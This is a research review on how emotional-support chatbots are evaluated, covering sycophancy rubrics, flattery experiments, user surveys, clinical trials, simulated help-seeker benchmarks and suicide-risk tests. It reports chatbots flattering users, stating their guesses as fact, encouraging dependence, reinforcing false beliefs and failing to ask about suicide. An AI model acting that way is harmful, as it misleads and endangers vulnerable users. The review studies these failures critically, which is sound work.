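Knowing which reply people prefer doesn't show what that reply did. In *What Users Cannot See* (May 2026, revised September), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues divided replies into nine behaviours. They developed the list with a clinical psychologist and used a statistical analysis to sort the behaviours into three groups.

| Group | Behaviour | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|
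| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treats the person's feelings as understandable |
| Soothe | Regulatory containment | Calms acute emotion |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirms the person's worth or competence |
| Reframe | Cognitive reappraisal | Offers another interpretation of what happened |
| Reframe | Psychoeducation | Explains the reaction with general psychological knowledge |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | Gently questions the person's moral view |
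| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agrees with the person about who is at fault |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | States the person's guess about motives or outcomes as fact |
| Endorse | Emotional amplification | Makes the emotion more intense |

Endorse was almost uncorrelated with the other two groups (0.04 with Soothe and −0.10 with Reframe), so a soothing reply may or may not take the person's side.

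Raters first decide whether each behaviour is present. If it is, they rate its severity from 1 to 4, and if not, they score it 0. For example, "It really does look like she's avoiding you" would get a 2 for appraisal endorsement because it hedges. "She clearly doesn't respect you" would get a 3, or a 4 if the reply added that this will never change.

With this method, researchers can report the share of replies that contain a behaviour, which is easier to interpret than an average severity. They also avoid calculating weighted kappa for behaviours that are mostly absent, where the statistic is unstable. Most usefully, they can tell whether raters overlooked a behaviour or noticed it but disagreed about its strength.

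The rubric somewhat undermines the separation between presence and severity, because severity level 1 often describes an absent behaviour. For appraisal endorsement, level 1 means "no endorsement", although a rater should use the scale only after deciding that endorsement is present. For emotional validation, one example reply at level 1 tells the person they are "probably overreacting a bit". That reply would score higher for validation than one that did not mention feelings.

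Chi, Ganesan and colleagues applied the rubric to GPT-5.6's replies to 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from communities for venting and half from communities for advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges from other companies, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the roughly 9,000 replies. Each Soothe behaviour appeared in at least 80% of the replies and each Reframe behaviour in at least 68%, while the Endorse behaviours appeared in 19% to 40%. The table shows how the instructions changed the scores, in standard deviations.

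| Instruction | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Both instructions made the replies more soothing, but the friend instruction raised Endorse and the therapist instruction lowered it. As a friend, the model stated the person's guesses as fact more often than it did as a therapist (by 13 percentage points) and agreed more often about blame (by 7 points). It did not use more heated language, so a developer who searched for angry or dramatic wording would miss most of the change. Replies to venting contained more endorsement than replies to requests for advice, and the gap between friend and therapist was wider for venting.

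To check the judges, the researchers asked two raters from a professional counselling programme to score 60 of the replies. They then showed 94 American adults without clinical training one post each, with its three replies in random order. About three of these adults rated each reply, and a behaviour counted as present if most of them said it was.

| Measure | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
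| Agreement between the two experts (weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between individual lay raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Behaviours marked by both experts that the lay majority caught | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Behaviours ruled out by both experts that the lay majority also ruled out | 59% | 80% | 86% |

The last row gives the specificity. For Endorse, lay raters seldom reported endorsement where the experts saw none, so their main mistake was missing endorsement that the experts saw.

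The evidence that lay raters are especially bad at spotting endorsement is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 60% is based on 18 of 30 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be between 42% and 75%, which includes the 67% for Reframe. The experts also had trouble with endorsement, although the test used only the cases on which they agreed. The LLM judges matched the experts' average on Endorse with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, but, as in other studies, an average is easier to match than one person.

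Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful. On a scale from 0 to 4, the default replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. The results ruled out a half-point difference between the friend and the therapist. Helpfulness ratings would therefore give a developer no reason to avoid the version that takes sides more often. But the versions differed only moderately in endorsement, so raters might still have shown a preference if they had directly compared replies with and without it.

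The researchers scored only first replies, and the lay raters were reading about other people's problems. Nobody measured whether the endorsement did any harm.

### Flattery after one chat and after three weeks

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested how this kind of agreement affects people. They instructed GPT-4o to act as either a flattering chatbot, which supported users' views and reasoning, or a neutral one, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. Both versions had the same instructions about tone. Across five experiments, 3,075 people had 12,766 conversations with the chatbots.

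In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots and rated it immediately afterwards. The flattering chatbot scored higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), for recognising people's strengths (0.73) and for making them feel certain about what to do (0.39). It scored no higher for practical advice or new perspectives. In another experiment, before talking to a chatbot, 592 people named someone they would normally confide in. After being flattered, they expected it to take slightly more effort to make that person understand, and felt less need to discuss the situation further.

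The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, on topics the researchers chose because the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants consistently felt better and more understood after talking to the flattering chatbot than to the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their contact with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

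That difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. People in the two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Participants who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 points for those who used the flattering one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this narrower gap made human contact less satisfying. Their analysis is consistent with that, but they did not vary the gap directly, so dissatisfaction with other people may instead have made the chatbot seem more understanding.

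Ibrahim and colleagues tested a more obvious explanation, that flattery turned participants against the people they had complained about. Among 1,099 people who discussed a conflict, those who had one conversation with the flattering chatbot blamed the other person no more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing the other side. This is the best evidence against the worry that endorsement hardens people's views of others. However, the researchers also cite earlier work in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. The question is still open, especially for someone who keeps returning to the same grievance.

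In one study, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. One chatbot flattered users, one was neutral and one challenged users' reasoning. The flattering chatbot was the most popular, chosen by 54.6% of people. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Pairwise comparisons in which users pick the chatbot they prefer, as in the overall question for ESConv, would therefore tend to favour flattering chatbots.

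### What users in distress report

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other mental health problems in the past year and had used a chatbot for support. About half (51.5%) reported suicidal thoughts, and 71.3% were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person.

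Participants rated the importance of seven qualities from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations came first (4.46), followed by openness about privacy (4.34), practical guidance (4.31), respectful pushback (4.21), recognising a crisis (4.16) and asking what kind of help they wanted (4.07). Emotional warmth came last, at 3.99.

All seven averages are high, so the order does not show that warmth is unimportant. Nearly all the participants had experienced warmth from chatbots, and people may give less weight to a quality they can take for granted. The order still seems inconsistent with the preference for flattery in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the two samples differed, or because people dislike flattery in principle but do not recognise it when a reply agrees with them. Some people also seek flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection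 and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed Reddit discussions and found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often wanted affirming replies.

Most of the 202 participants were satisfied, and 74.8% found their conversations helpful or relieving often or very often. Only 3.0% said that the conversations were often or very often harmful. But 54.0% had met at least one of three behaviours that Varadarajan and colleagues call harm-facilitating:

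- encouraging or normalising something harmful
- discouraging the person from talking to other people or professionals
- reinforcing an ungrounded belief

The figure was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those who had them, and 90.5% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. People with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as the others, but more reliance on the chatbot and more harmful experiences. An average satisfaction score would not show this difference.

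About four in five participants had also encountered generic or repetitive replies, and the more often they did, the more negative outcomes they reported (a correlation of 0.37). A popular template for empathy may therefore do well in comparisons of single replies but less well with regular users.

Many rubrics give credit for referrals. The chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, but people who received this suggestion more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional. People whose chatbot more often suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. However, people who already had someone to turn to may have prompted that suggestion, so the link does not show that the suggestion led to the contact.

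These reports are from memory and cover a whole year and many different chatbots, and the researchers did not see the conversations. Someone whose false belief a chatbot reinforced may still hold it and so not report the problem. Someone who is very distressed may remember bad replies more easily or interpret neutral ones as harmful. A survey at one point in time also can't show whether bad replies increased people's distress or distressed people had riskier conversations.

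The wording of survey questions also matters. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, another survey, found that only 11% of users reported negative situations, such as feeling misunderstood or receiving incorrect information. Its participants may have been less unwell, but people also probably report more problems when a survey lists specific behaviours.

### Whether a good bond predicts improvement

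Clinical trials measure symptoms over weeks instead of impressions of a reply. Some also measure therapeutic alliance, which combines the user's bond with the therapist or chatbot and their agreement on goals and tasks. Alliance overlaps with perceived empathy, since users rate, among other things, whether the chatbot understands what they are trying to achieve. In therapy between people, alliance correlates modestly but consistently with improvement, with a coefficient of about 0.28.

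The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either used it for four weeks with daily prompts or joined a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly among those who used it. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users reported an alliance with the chatbot similar to what patients report with human therapists. The average alliance score was about 3.6, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review that found most other chatbot studies did not measure alliance directly.

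Researchers have to check whether the users with a stronger alliance improved more. A good average alliance alongside a fall in symptoms does not show that one led to the other, because everyone might have liked Therabot about equally, while those who practised its exercises improved most.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety who used Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot. Users who reported a stronger alliance with Ash after two weeks had improved more by week six. Alliance explained 9% of the variation in improvement for depression and 11% for anxiety. These figures are equivalent to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.33, much like those for human therapists.

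Alliance predicted improvement, but only weakly, and it may not have caused it. Some users had probably begun to feel better within the first two weeks and may have rated Ash more highly as a result. The study had no comparison group, and it included only people who completed at least one later assessment, which would leave out many who gave up early. Two of the four researchers worked for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The average alliance at week six was high, at 3.96 out of 5, yet the researchers classed 48% of participants as non-responders, so many people evidently got on well with the chatbot without getting much better.

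In the Swedish trial *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) assigned 102 adults with social anxiety to one of two AI therapies or a waiting list for four weeks. Users of both therapies formed an alliance early and kept it throughout. Their symptoms fell, but so did those of people on the waiting list. Neither therapy was significantly better than waiting when treatment ended, though one was a month later. With about 34 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, it shows that a good alliance and falling symptoms could be misleading without a comparison group.

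General chatbots can also reduce symptoms. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, people who used either ChatGPT or a chatbot designed for therapy had fewer depressive symptoms after three weeks than people who used neither. The result supports using such chatbots, but it doesn't identify which qualities of the replies helped.

The trials by Hull and colleagues and by Hlynsson and colleagues can't show whether a chatbot that scores higher for expressed empathy, on EPITOME or any other rubric, does more to relieve depression or anxiety. To test this, researchers would have to score the replies each person received and check whether the scores predicted that person's recovery. Hull and colleagues did not analyse what was said in the conversations. Hlynsson and colleagues could not, because their app encrypted the messages on participants' phones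 to protect their privacy.

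## Tests that use simulated help-seekers

Following real users for weeks is too slow for a developer who changes a chatbot every few days. Many researchers therefore use a simulated help-seeker, a language model given a profile and told to act as a person in distress.

Showing every chatbot the same recorded conversation and scoring its next reply would be cheaper than simulating a help-seeker, but it cannot test a whole conversation because each reply changes what the person says next. Suppose a supporter in the recording tells a woman to apologise to her sister, and she answers, "I already tried that." If a chatbot instead asks what her sister said when they last spoke, the recorded answer makes no sense. The researcher can score the chatbot's question but cannot find out how the woman would have answered, or whether the chatbot would have made good use of her answer. Pombal writes in *Inside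 MindEval* that recorded tests also miss problems that build up over many messages, such as the effect of constant reassurance, and that developers can more easily tune a chatbot to do well on such tests.

### From profile to score

The researcher starts with a profile of the simulated person, which gives their age, work, problem and personality, and often how willing they are to talk. A role-play model uses the profile to write the first message, then talks to the chatbot until they reach a fixed number of turns or the simulated person leaves. A person or an LLM judge then scores the transcript. Every chatbot is tested with the same simulated people, as in ESC-Judge, by Madani and Srihari, although no two conversations are identical.

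*ESC-Eval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an early version of this method, turned seven existing datasets into 2,801 role cards and trained a model called ESC-Role to act them out, because GPT-4 did not behave enough like a confused person. ESC-Role talked to 14 language models, and human annotators still scored the dialogues. Models trained for emotional support scored higher than general assistants such as ChatGPT, but lower than people. *EmoHarbor* (Ye, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ESC-Eval's criteria as general ones, such as fluency, empathy and informativeness.

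ESC-Eval then trained a scorer, ESC-RANK, on the annotators' ratings. It beat GPT-4 by 35 points at scoring the dialogues. Much of that lead probably reflects these particular annotators' rating habits, which ESC-RANK was trained to reproduce and GPT-4 was not. This makes ESC-RANK a good substitute for the same annotators, but it may be less reliable for newer chatbots whose replies differ from those it was trained on.

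### Simulated patients and clinical criteria

In *MindEval*, Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) simulated therapy sessions between a chatbot and a patient played by a language model. They drew each patient's traits from a large pool and had a language model turn them into a four-paragraph life story, because without one the patients kept reverting to a few generic lives. They also told the patient model to write short messages, avoid polished self-analysis and feel free to disagree or withdraw. The chatbot received a summary of the patient, but not the life story or the scoring criteria.

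To check realism, the researchers had ten psychologists act as patients from 20 of these profiles. GPT-5 then played the same patients, once with the full instructions and three times with parts missing. The researchers placed 432 of the psychologists' messages and the model's versions on a two-dimensional map, where messages with similar wording and content lie close together. GPT-5's messages were closest to the psychologists' when it had the full instructions.

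This shows that the full instructions work better than the reduced ones, but the patients may still be unrealistic. The mapping method, t-SNE, keeps neighbouring messages together but distorts longer distances, so an average distance on the map is a rough measure. The psychologists were also acting, but they wrote most of the brief, guarded replies, and the experts who read the simulated sessions found that the simulated patients confided too easily and accepted suggestions too readily.

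The check on the judge is more convincing. Four psychologists and an LLM judge scored 60 conversations, in which three chatbots each talked to 20 simulated patients. Pombal and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which, leaving ties aside, is

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs of conversations that two raters put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The judge's τ with the psychologists' average was 0.38. Each psychologist's τ with the average of the other three was between 0.16 and 0.40, so the judge did about as well as a psychologist. But a τ of 0.38 means two raters order only 69% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Pombal and colleagues call such values moderate to high by the standards of machine translation research. Like the judges in MentalBench, this judge can compare chatbots over many conversations, but its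 score for a single session is unreliable.

In the main test, 12 language models from 2025 each held 20-turn sessions with 50 simulated patients. The judge scored each session from 1 to 6 on five criteria.

| Criterion | Lowest model average | Highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 2.18 | 3.79 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 2.31 | 4.58 |
| Understanding the patient and adapting | 2.28 | 3.67 |
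| Therapeutic relationship | 2.28 | 4.03 |
| Communication faults typical of AI, such as wordiness and stock phrases | 1.75 | 3.11 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall average (3.83), followed by GLM-4.6 (3.76), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.68) and GPT-5 (3.60). The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored higher (3.43) than the 27-billion-parameter version (3.35), so larger models were not always better. Scores were up to 5% lower with severely ill patients, and they fell on every criterion when sessions grew from 20 to 40 turns. Limiting replies to fewer than five sentences raised the average score, which suggests that the judge was not simply giving longer replies higher scores.

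Scores below 4 aren't enough to establish Pombal and colleagues' conclusion that even leading models are probably unsuitable for mental health care. The rubric reserves 5 and 6 for exceptional work that even good therapists seldom achieve, and no human therapist took the test, so nobody knows whether a competent one would score 3.8 or 5. The sessions also leave out imminent self-harm and other emergencies. An early version of the rubric included crisis management, but the models hardly differed on it. Other tests, such as Transluce's, simulate crises.

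Sword Health, which develops its own language models for mental health, created MindEval. The company benefits commercially if general chatbots look inadequate for therapy, and its staff chose the criteria. However, it published the code, prompts and psychologists' ratings, so outsiders can recalculate the agreement or change the criteria.

### Following the simulated person's mood

Researchers can track how the simulated person feels instead of scoring what the chatbot says. Tan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this with the ETrajEval benchmark in *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*. GPT-4o played a user in 118 situations for 40 turns after the opening exchange. Zero, one or three things could go wrong for the user during a conversation. For example, someone who regretted their choices in life might go to a family gathering and hear about more successful relatives. The chatbot was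 not told of the event and had to notice the change in the user's messages.

A sentiment classifier gave each of the user's turns a score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). The simplest measure, the baseline emotional level, is the average of these scores over T turns:

BEL = (1/T) Σ sₜ

An average does not show how quickly someone recovers, so Tan and colleagues also divide the scale into levels and calculate how often the user moves from one to another. If mᵢⱼ is the probability of going from level i to level j after a reply, the emotional trajectory volatility is

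ETV = Σ ω(eᵢ) × (eⱼ − eᵢ) × (mᵢⱼ − mⱼᵢ), summed over all pairs in which j is higher than i

Here eᵢ is the value of level i, and the weight ω makes an improvement count more when the person starts from a very low level. Despite the name, a higher ETV is better.

Suppose there are only two levels, 0 (low) and 1 (high), and the weight is 1. With one chatbot, the user moves up after 40% of low turns and down after 10% of high ones, so ETV is 0.3. With another, the figures are 4% and 1%, so ETV is 0.03. In a long enough conversation, both users would spend 80% of their turns at the high level and have the same BEL, but the second would stay at the low level for much longer at a time.

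The third measure, the emotional centroid position, compares the user's average state before replies with the average after them. If the probabilities are simple counts from one conversation, the "after" average is the same as BEL, and the difference between the two averages is only the user's total change divided by the number of turns.

Among 18 models, Kimi K2 had the highest English average, at 49.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, and Mistral 3.2 had the lowest, at 33.9. Nearly all the models scored higher in English than in Chinese. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a difference in support ability, but some of the gap may come from their classifier, which matched human labels on about 90% of English turns and only 75% of Chinese ones. They checked the classifier on everyday and television dialogue, not on support conversations.

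Mood is also an incomplete criterion. If the simulated woman's mood improved when a chatbot called her sister cruel, the chatbot would get a higher BEL and ETV for taking sides. Tan and colleagues reduce this risk by instructing the chatbots to use established ways of regulating emotion, such as reinterpreting a situation, but the measures do not penalise a chatbot for endorsing the help-seeker's view.

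### Judging from inside the profile

Ye and colleagues had the simulated person rate the conversation. They argue that an outside judge overlooks how differently people take the same words. A perfectionist who hears "Don't be too hard on yourself" after a failed presentation may feel that the supporter is belittling their sense of responsibility, while someone more resilient may find it encouraging.

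EmoHarbor divides the simulated person into three parts, all of which see the profile P. After each reply Rₜ, a "thinker" uses the profile and the person's private memory H to write down an internal state:

ISₜ = f(H, P, Rₜ) = (cₜ, eₜ, gₜ)

The state consists of what the person thinks about the situation (c), what they feel (e) and what they now want from the conversation (g). A "talker" turns this into the next message. The chatbot sees only the message, so a person can write "Thanks, that helps" while thinking that the advice was useless. At the end, an "evaluator" reads the whole private record and gives ten scores from 1 to 5:

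E = f(H, P)

To test the evaluator, Ye and colleagues had 50 people discuss real problems with five chatbots and rate the conversations. This produced 183 usable dialogues, which Qwen3-235B then rated when given different amounts of information.

| What the judge could use | Average correlation with participants | Solving the problem | Improving mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
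| The conversation and the profile | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| The conversation, the profile and simulated thoughts | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

This evidence is unusually relevant because the judge was assessed on how well it matched the people who received the support. Information about the person clearly helped, even though the person's thoughts were a model's guesses. The correlations are still moderate, and because real people wrote the messages, the test does not show whether simulated people behave like real ones.

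In the main test of 20 models, average scores ranged from 1.73 for SoulChat2.0, a small model trained for support, to 4.13 for Qwen3-235B. Most models scored higher for safety and consistency than for solving the user's problem or improving their mood. Simulated users often left before the 15-turn limit. Ye and colleagues count this as failure because the main reason was poor support, but some people also say "That's all" when they have the help they wanted.

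### Help-seekers who resist help

In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, published in January 2026, Heo, Jin and Jo describe a simulated help-seeker that is less cooperative than one that answers every question and thanks the chatbot for its advice. They collected 11,066 Reddit conversations and used 8,868 of them to train a language model to follow nine features, including resistance to advice, engagement, willingness to disclose, message length and swearing. Three graduate students in clinical psychology judged this simulator more psychologically plausible than ESC-Judge's in 62% of comparisons, and more plausible than ESC-Role's in 68%.

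Seven chatbots talked to both this simulator and the older, cooperative ones. All seven scored well on support skills with the older simulators, and their scores differed little. With the new one, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed noticeably. They repeated apologies when the simulator resisted and kept asking similar questions when it gave short answers.

An LLM judge might have given the chatbots lower scores just because the user was unpleasant, so two graduate students also rated 60 of the dialogues. The table shows how much lower the chatbots scored, on a scale from 1 to 5, than they did with ESC-Judge's simulated people.

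| Skill | Drop according to the students | Drop according to the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the problem | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Comforting | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Suggestions | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| Sharing experience | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Giving information | 1.92 | 1.47 |

The students saw an even larger drop in four of the five skills, so the effect is not limited to the LLM judge. The drop may still overstate the chatbots' weakness, because a person who answers "Not much" gives any supporter little to respond to. No human supporter talked to the same simulated people, so it is unknown how much of the drop was avoidable. The simulator also follows its profiles imperfectly, with an average F1 score of 0.55 out of 1, so some conversations labelled resistant may not have been.

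In May, Yang and colleagues tested 17 systems in Chinese with a simulator based on the counsellors' role-play. Its instructions set the simulated person's engagement, resistance, style of expression and disclosure. A separate emotion controller chose the person's next emotion and, with a 30% chance each time, forced it to be worse than the last. The table shows scores out of 5, first with a cooperative person and then with a difficult one. The cooperative scores are calculated from the percentage drops they report.

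| System | Empathy | Engagement | Mood improvement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 4.9 → 1.8 | 4.9 → 1.5 | 5.0 → 4.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 4.8 → 2.3 | 4.4 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.1 | 4.9 → 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.3 → 2.1 | 3.6 → 1.2 | 3.4 → 1.1 | 4.9 → 3.5 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 4.4 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 1.1 | 3.2 → 1.0 | 4.9 → 3.3 |

The cooperative test was too easy for GPT-5.4, which scored near the maximum. On the difficult test, all four systems scored near the minimum for mood, partly by design. If the controller updates the emotion five times, there is an 83% chance that it forces at least one deterioration, whatever the chatbot says. The instruction to be disengaged also lowers the engagement score. The comparison between systems is still fair because they all faced the same rules, but the absolute scores depend on how difficult Yang and colleagues made the simulator.

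Large general models scored highest in both tests, which they had not done in ESC-Eval two years earlier. When a simulated person rejected its opening question and asked for practical help, GPT-5.4 acknowledged the mismatch and changed its approach. EmoLLM, a specialised system, kept recommending patience and communication after the person said this was impractical.

### How simulated conversations differ from real ones

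In November, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten sets of counselling dialogues in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*. Only ESConv consists entirely of real conversations between people seeking and giving support. A language model labelled the emotion in every message and the counsellor's strategy, and the researchers converted the emotion labels into distress scores. The table compares ESConv with the two sets in which one model played the help-seeker and another played the counsellor, as in a benchmark.

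| | ESConv | SimPsyDial (GPT-4) | Gong and colleagues' own dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end positively | 67% | 84% | 20% |
| How often the person's mood changes between messages | 39% | 33% | 12% |
| Share of counsellor turns that give suggestions | 15% | 49% | 38% |
| Share that disclose something personal | 12% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Affirmations followed by lower distress | 45% | 42% | 37% |

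Simulated people are therefore not always too easy to comfort. Some recovered more often than real ones, while others hardly recovered at all. A more consistent difference was that the person's feelings depended less on what the counsellor had just said. Gong and colleagues measured this with conditional mutual information,

I(Xₜ; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ)

where X is the counsellor's strategy or emotion and Y is the person's level of distress. It shows how much X helps to predict the next level of distress when the current one is already known. They also corrected for the stage of the conversation, because two models that both follow a script from despair to hope would otherwise appear to respond to each other. All eight fully synthetic sets were significantly below ESConv when X was the counsellor's emotion, and six were when X was the strategy.

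Better instructions only partly helped. When Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write both sides of a conversation and told it how real recovery unfolds, the first sign of recovery moved from 26% to 38% of the way through, closer to the 56% in ESConv. The link between strategy and distress rose only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, compared with 0.039 in ESConv. Three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, closed less than 15% of the gap in such turn-by-turn measures.

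The simulated help-seeker is only part of the cause. In the dialogues generated by Gong and colleagues' two separate models, affirmations and suggestions made up 86% of the counsellor's turns, and such repetition gives the help-seeker little to react to. ESConv is also an imperfect standard, because its creators selected conversations partly on whether the help-seeker improved.

Gong and colleagues did not measure the effect on benchmark scores, but it should make differences between chatbots smaller. A poor chatbot gets credit if simulated people cheer up on schedule, and a good one gets none if they stay miserable whatever it says. Scores based on mood, like those in ETrajEval, and ratings by the simulated person are the most vulnerable. A judge who checks whether the chatbot asked open questions depends less on the person's recovery, but poor questioning still looks adequate when the simulated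 person volunteers everything.

### When related models play several parts

In most of these tests, the model that plays the help-seeker or the judge is closely related to one of the chatbots.

| Test | Help-seeker | Judge | Related chatbot and its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3rd of 12 |
| ETrajEval | GPT-4o | Sentiment classifier | ChatGPT-4o, 2nd of 18 in English |
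| EmoHarbor | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, 1st of 20; GPT-4o, 10th |
| Heo and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, retrained | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 mini, 1st of 7 |
| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max | Qwen 3.6 Plus, 3rd of 17; DeepSeek-V3.2, 7th |

This can make a test circular. Suppose all three models have learned to treat "That sounds really hard" as comforting. The chatbot writes it, the simulated woman responds as if she feels better, and the judge gives a high score, but no real person has confirmed that it would comfort anyone. The ranks don't prove favouritism, since several of these chatbots do well in other tests, and Qwen3-235B led Gemini 2.5 Pro in EmoHarbor by only 0.01 points. But Qwen3-235B was also the judge in EmoHarbor, so a lead that small should not count.

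Replacing the model that acts as the patient or the judge shows how much a ranking depends on that model. When Pombal and colleagues used GPT-5 as the patient instead of Claude, 9 of the 66 pairs of chatbots changed order. With GPT-5 as the judge, 6 pairs changed order, and GPT-5 rose by an average of 1.6 places in its own rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell slightly when it was the judge, but it was already first overall and had little room to rise.

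Training can also be circular if a model is trained and tested with the same simulator. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 2,000 conversations between GPT-5.4 and simulated people, half of them difficult. In tests with difficult simulated people, its score for adapting its strategy rose from 1.28 to 2.62. The model may have become better at supporting people, or just better at handling this simulator. Distinguishing the two would require conversations with real help-seekers or a very different simulator.

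Using models from different companies reduces favouritism, but it can't remove errors the models all share. As in HEART, the LLM judges in MindEval agreed more with each other than with people, Pombal reports. A ranking could therefore stay the same whichever models are used and still be wrong about what helps people. The participants' ratings in EmoHarbor are a better check for such errors, but they cover only five chatbots.

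## Benchmarks for mental-health risk and companionship

A chatbot can be kind in every message and still leave a person in danger. Researchers have therefore built separate benchmarks for conversations about suicide, psychosis and mania, and a few that check whether chatbots encourage people to depend on them. Most of these benchmarks use simulated help-seekers and LLM judges.

### How a warm reply can fail

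Suppose the woman whose sister has stopped answering writes, "It's fine. I won't be anyone's problem much longer." A chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry. You sound exhausted, and you deserve some kindness." The reply acknowledges her feelings, but she may be thinking about suicide, and the chatbot has not asked. Even if it asked and she said yes, it could still fail her by offering only sympathy, without giving her a crisis line or suggesting that she call someone who could stay with her.

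Sympathy can also do harm when it confirms a false belief. If the woman came to believe that her sister was sending her coded messages through the radio, a chatbot that replied "It must be frightening to be the only one who can hear them" would be treating a delusion as fact. It is harder to tell from a single message that a chatbot is encouraging dependence. "You'll always have me, even if she never comes back" might comfort her at the time but make her less likely to call a friend later.

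In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues found that chatbots were seldom unkind but often failed to ask about suicide or refer people to help. They were testing VERA-MH, a benchmark for conversations with people who may be suicidal. Simulated users held 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and three clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions. The table shows how often the clinicians chose the worst rating, "high potential for harm", calculated from the published counts.

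| Dimension | Worst rating | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects possible risk | 1.5% | Did not respond to a sign of risk |
| Confirms the risk | 53.7% | Did not ask whether the person was suicidal or unsafe |
| Guides the person to human care | 49.6% | Gave no specific crisis service that is open at all hours |
| Holds a supportive conversation | 0.7% | Judged the person or validated too much (one rating each) |
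| Keeps to the limits of an AI | 13.7% | Diagnosed the person |

A rater who considered only tone would have found almost nothing wrong with these conversations. But the label "high potential for harm" is somewhat strong. Clinicians judged the suicide risk to be low in 47% of their ratings of the simulated users, and leaving out a crisis line matters less for someone at low risk than for someone with a plan.

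### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose two chatbots each talk to 1,000 people in distress, and a judge scores every conversation from 0 to 100. Chatbot B is slightly better than chatbot A in nearly every conversation, but it tells five people about methods of suicide.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable conversations | 1,000, each scoring 88 | 995, each scoring 92 |
| Conversations that describe methods of suicide | 0 | 5, each scoring 0 |
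| Average score | 88.0 | 91.5 |

B's average is 3.5 points higher, and it would still be higher if B described methods to 43 of the 1,000 people. Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week tell ChatGPT about a suicidal plan or intention. B's failure rate of 0.5% would affect about 6,000 of them each week.

The obvious remedy is to report grave failures separately. VERA-MH partly does this, because the most serious fault on each dimension determines the conversation's rating for that dimension. For example, a chatbot that encourages someone to see a doctor but ignores an immediate danger gets the worst rating on the dimension of guiding people to care.

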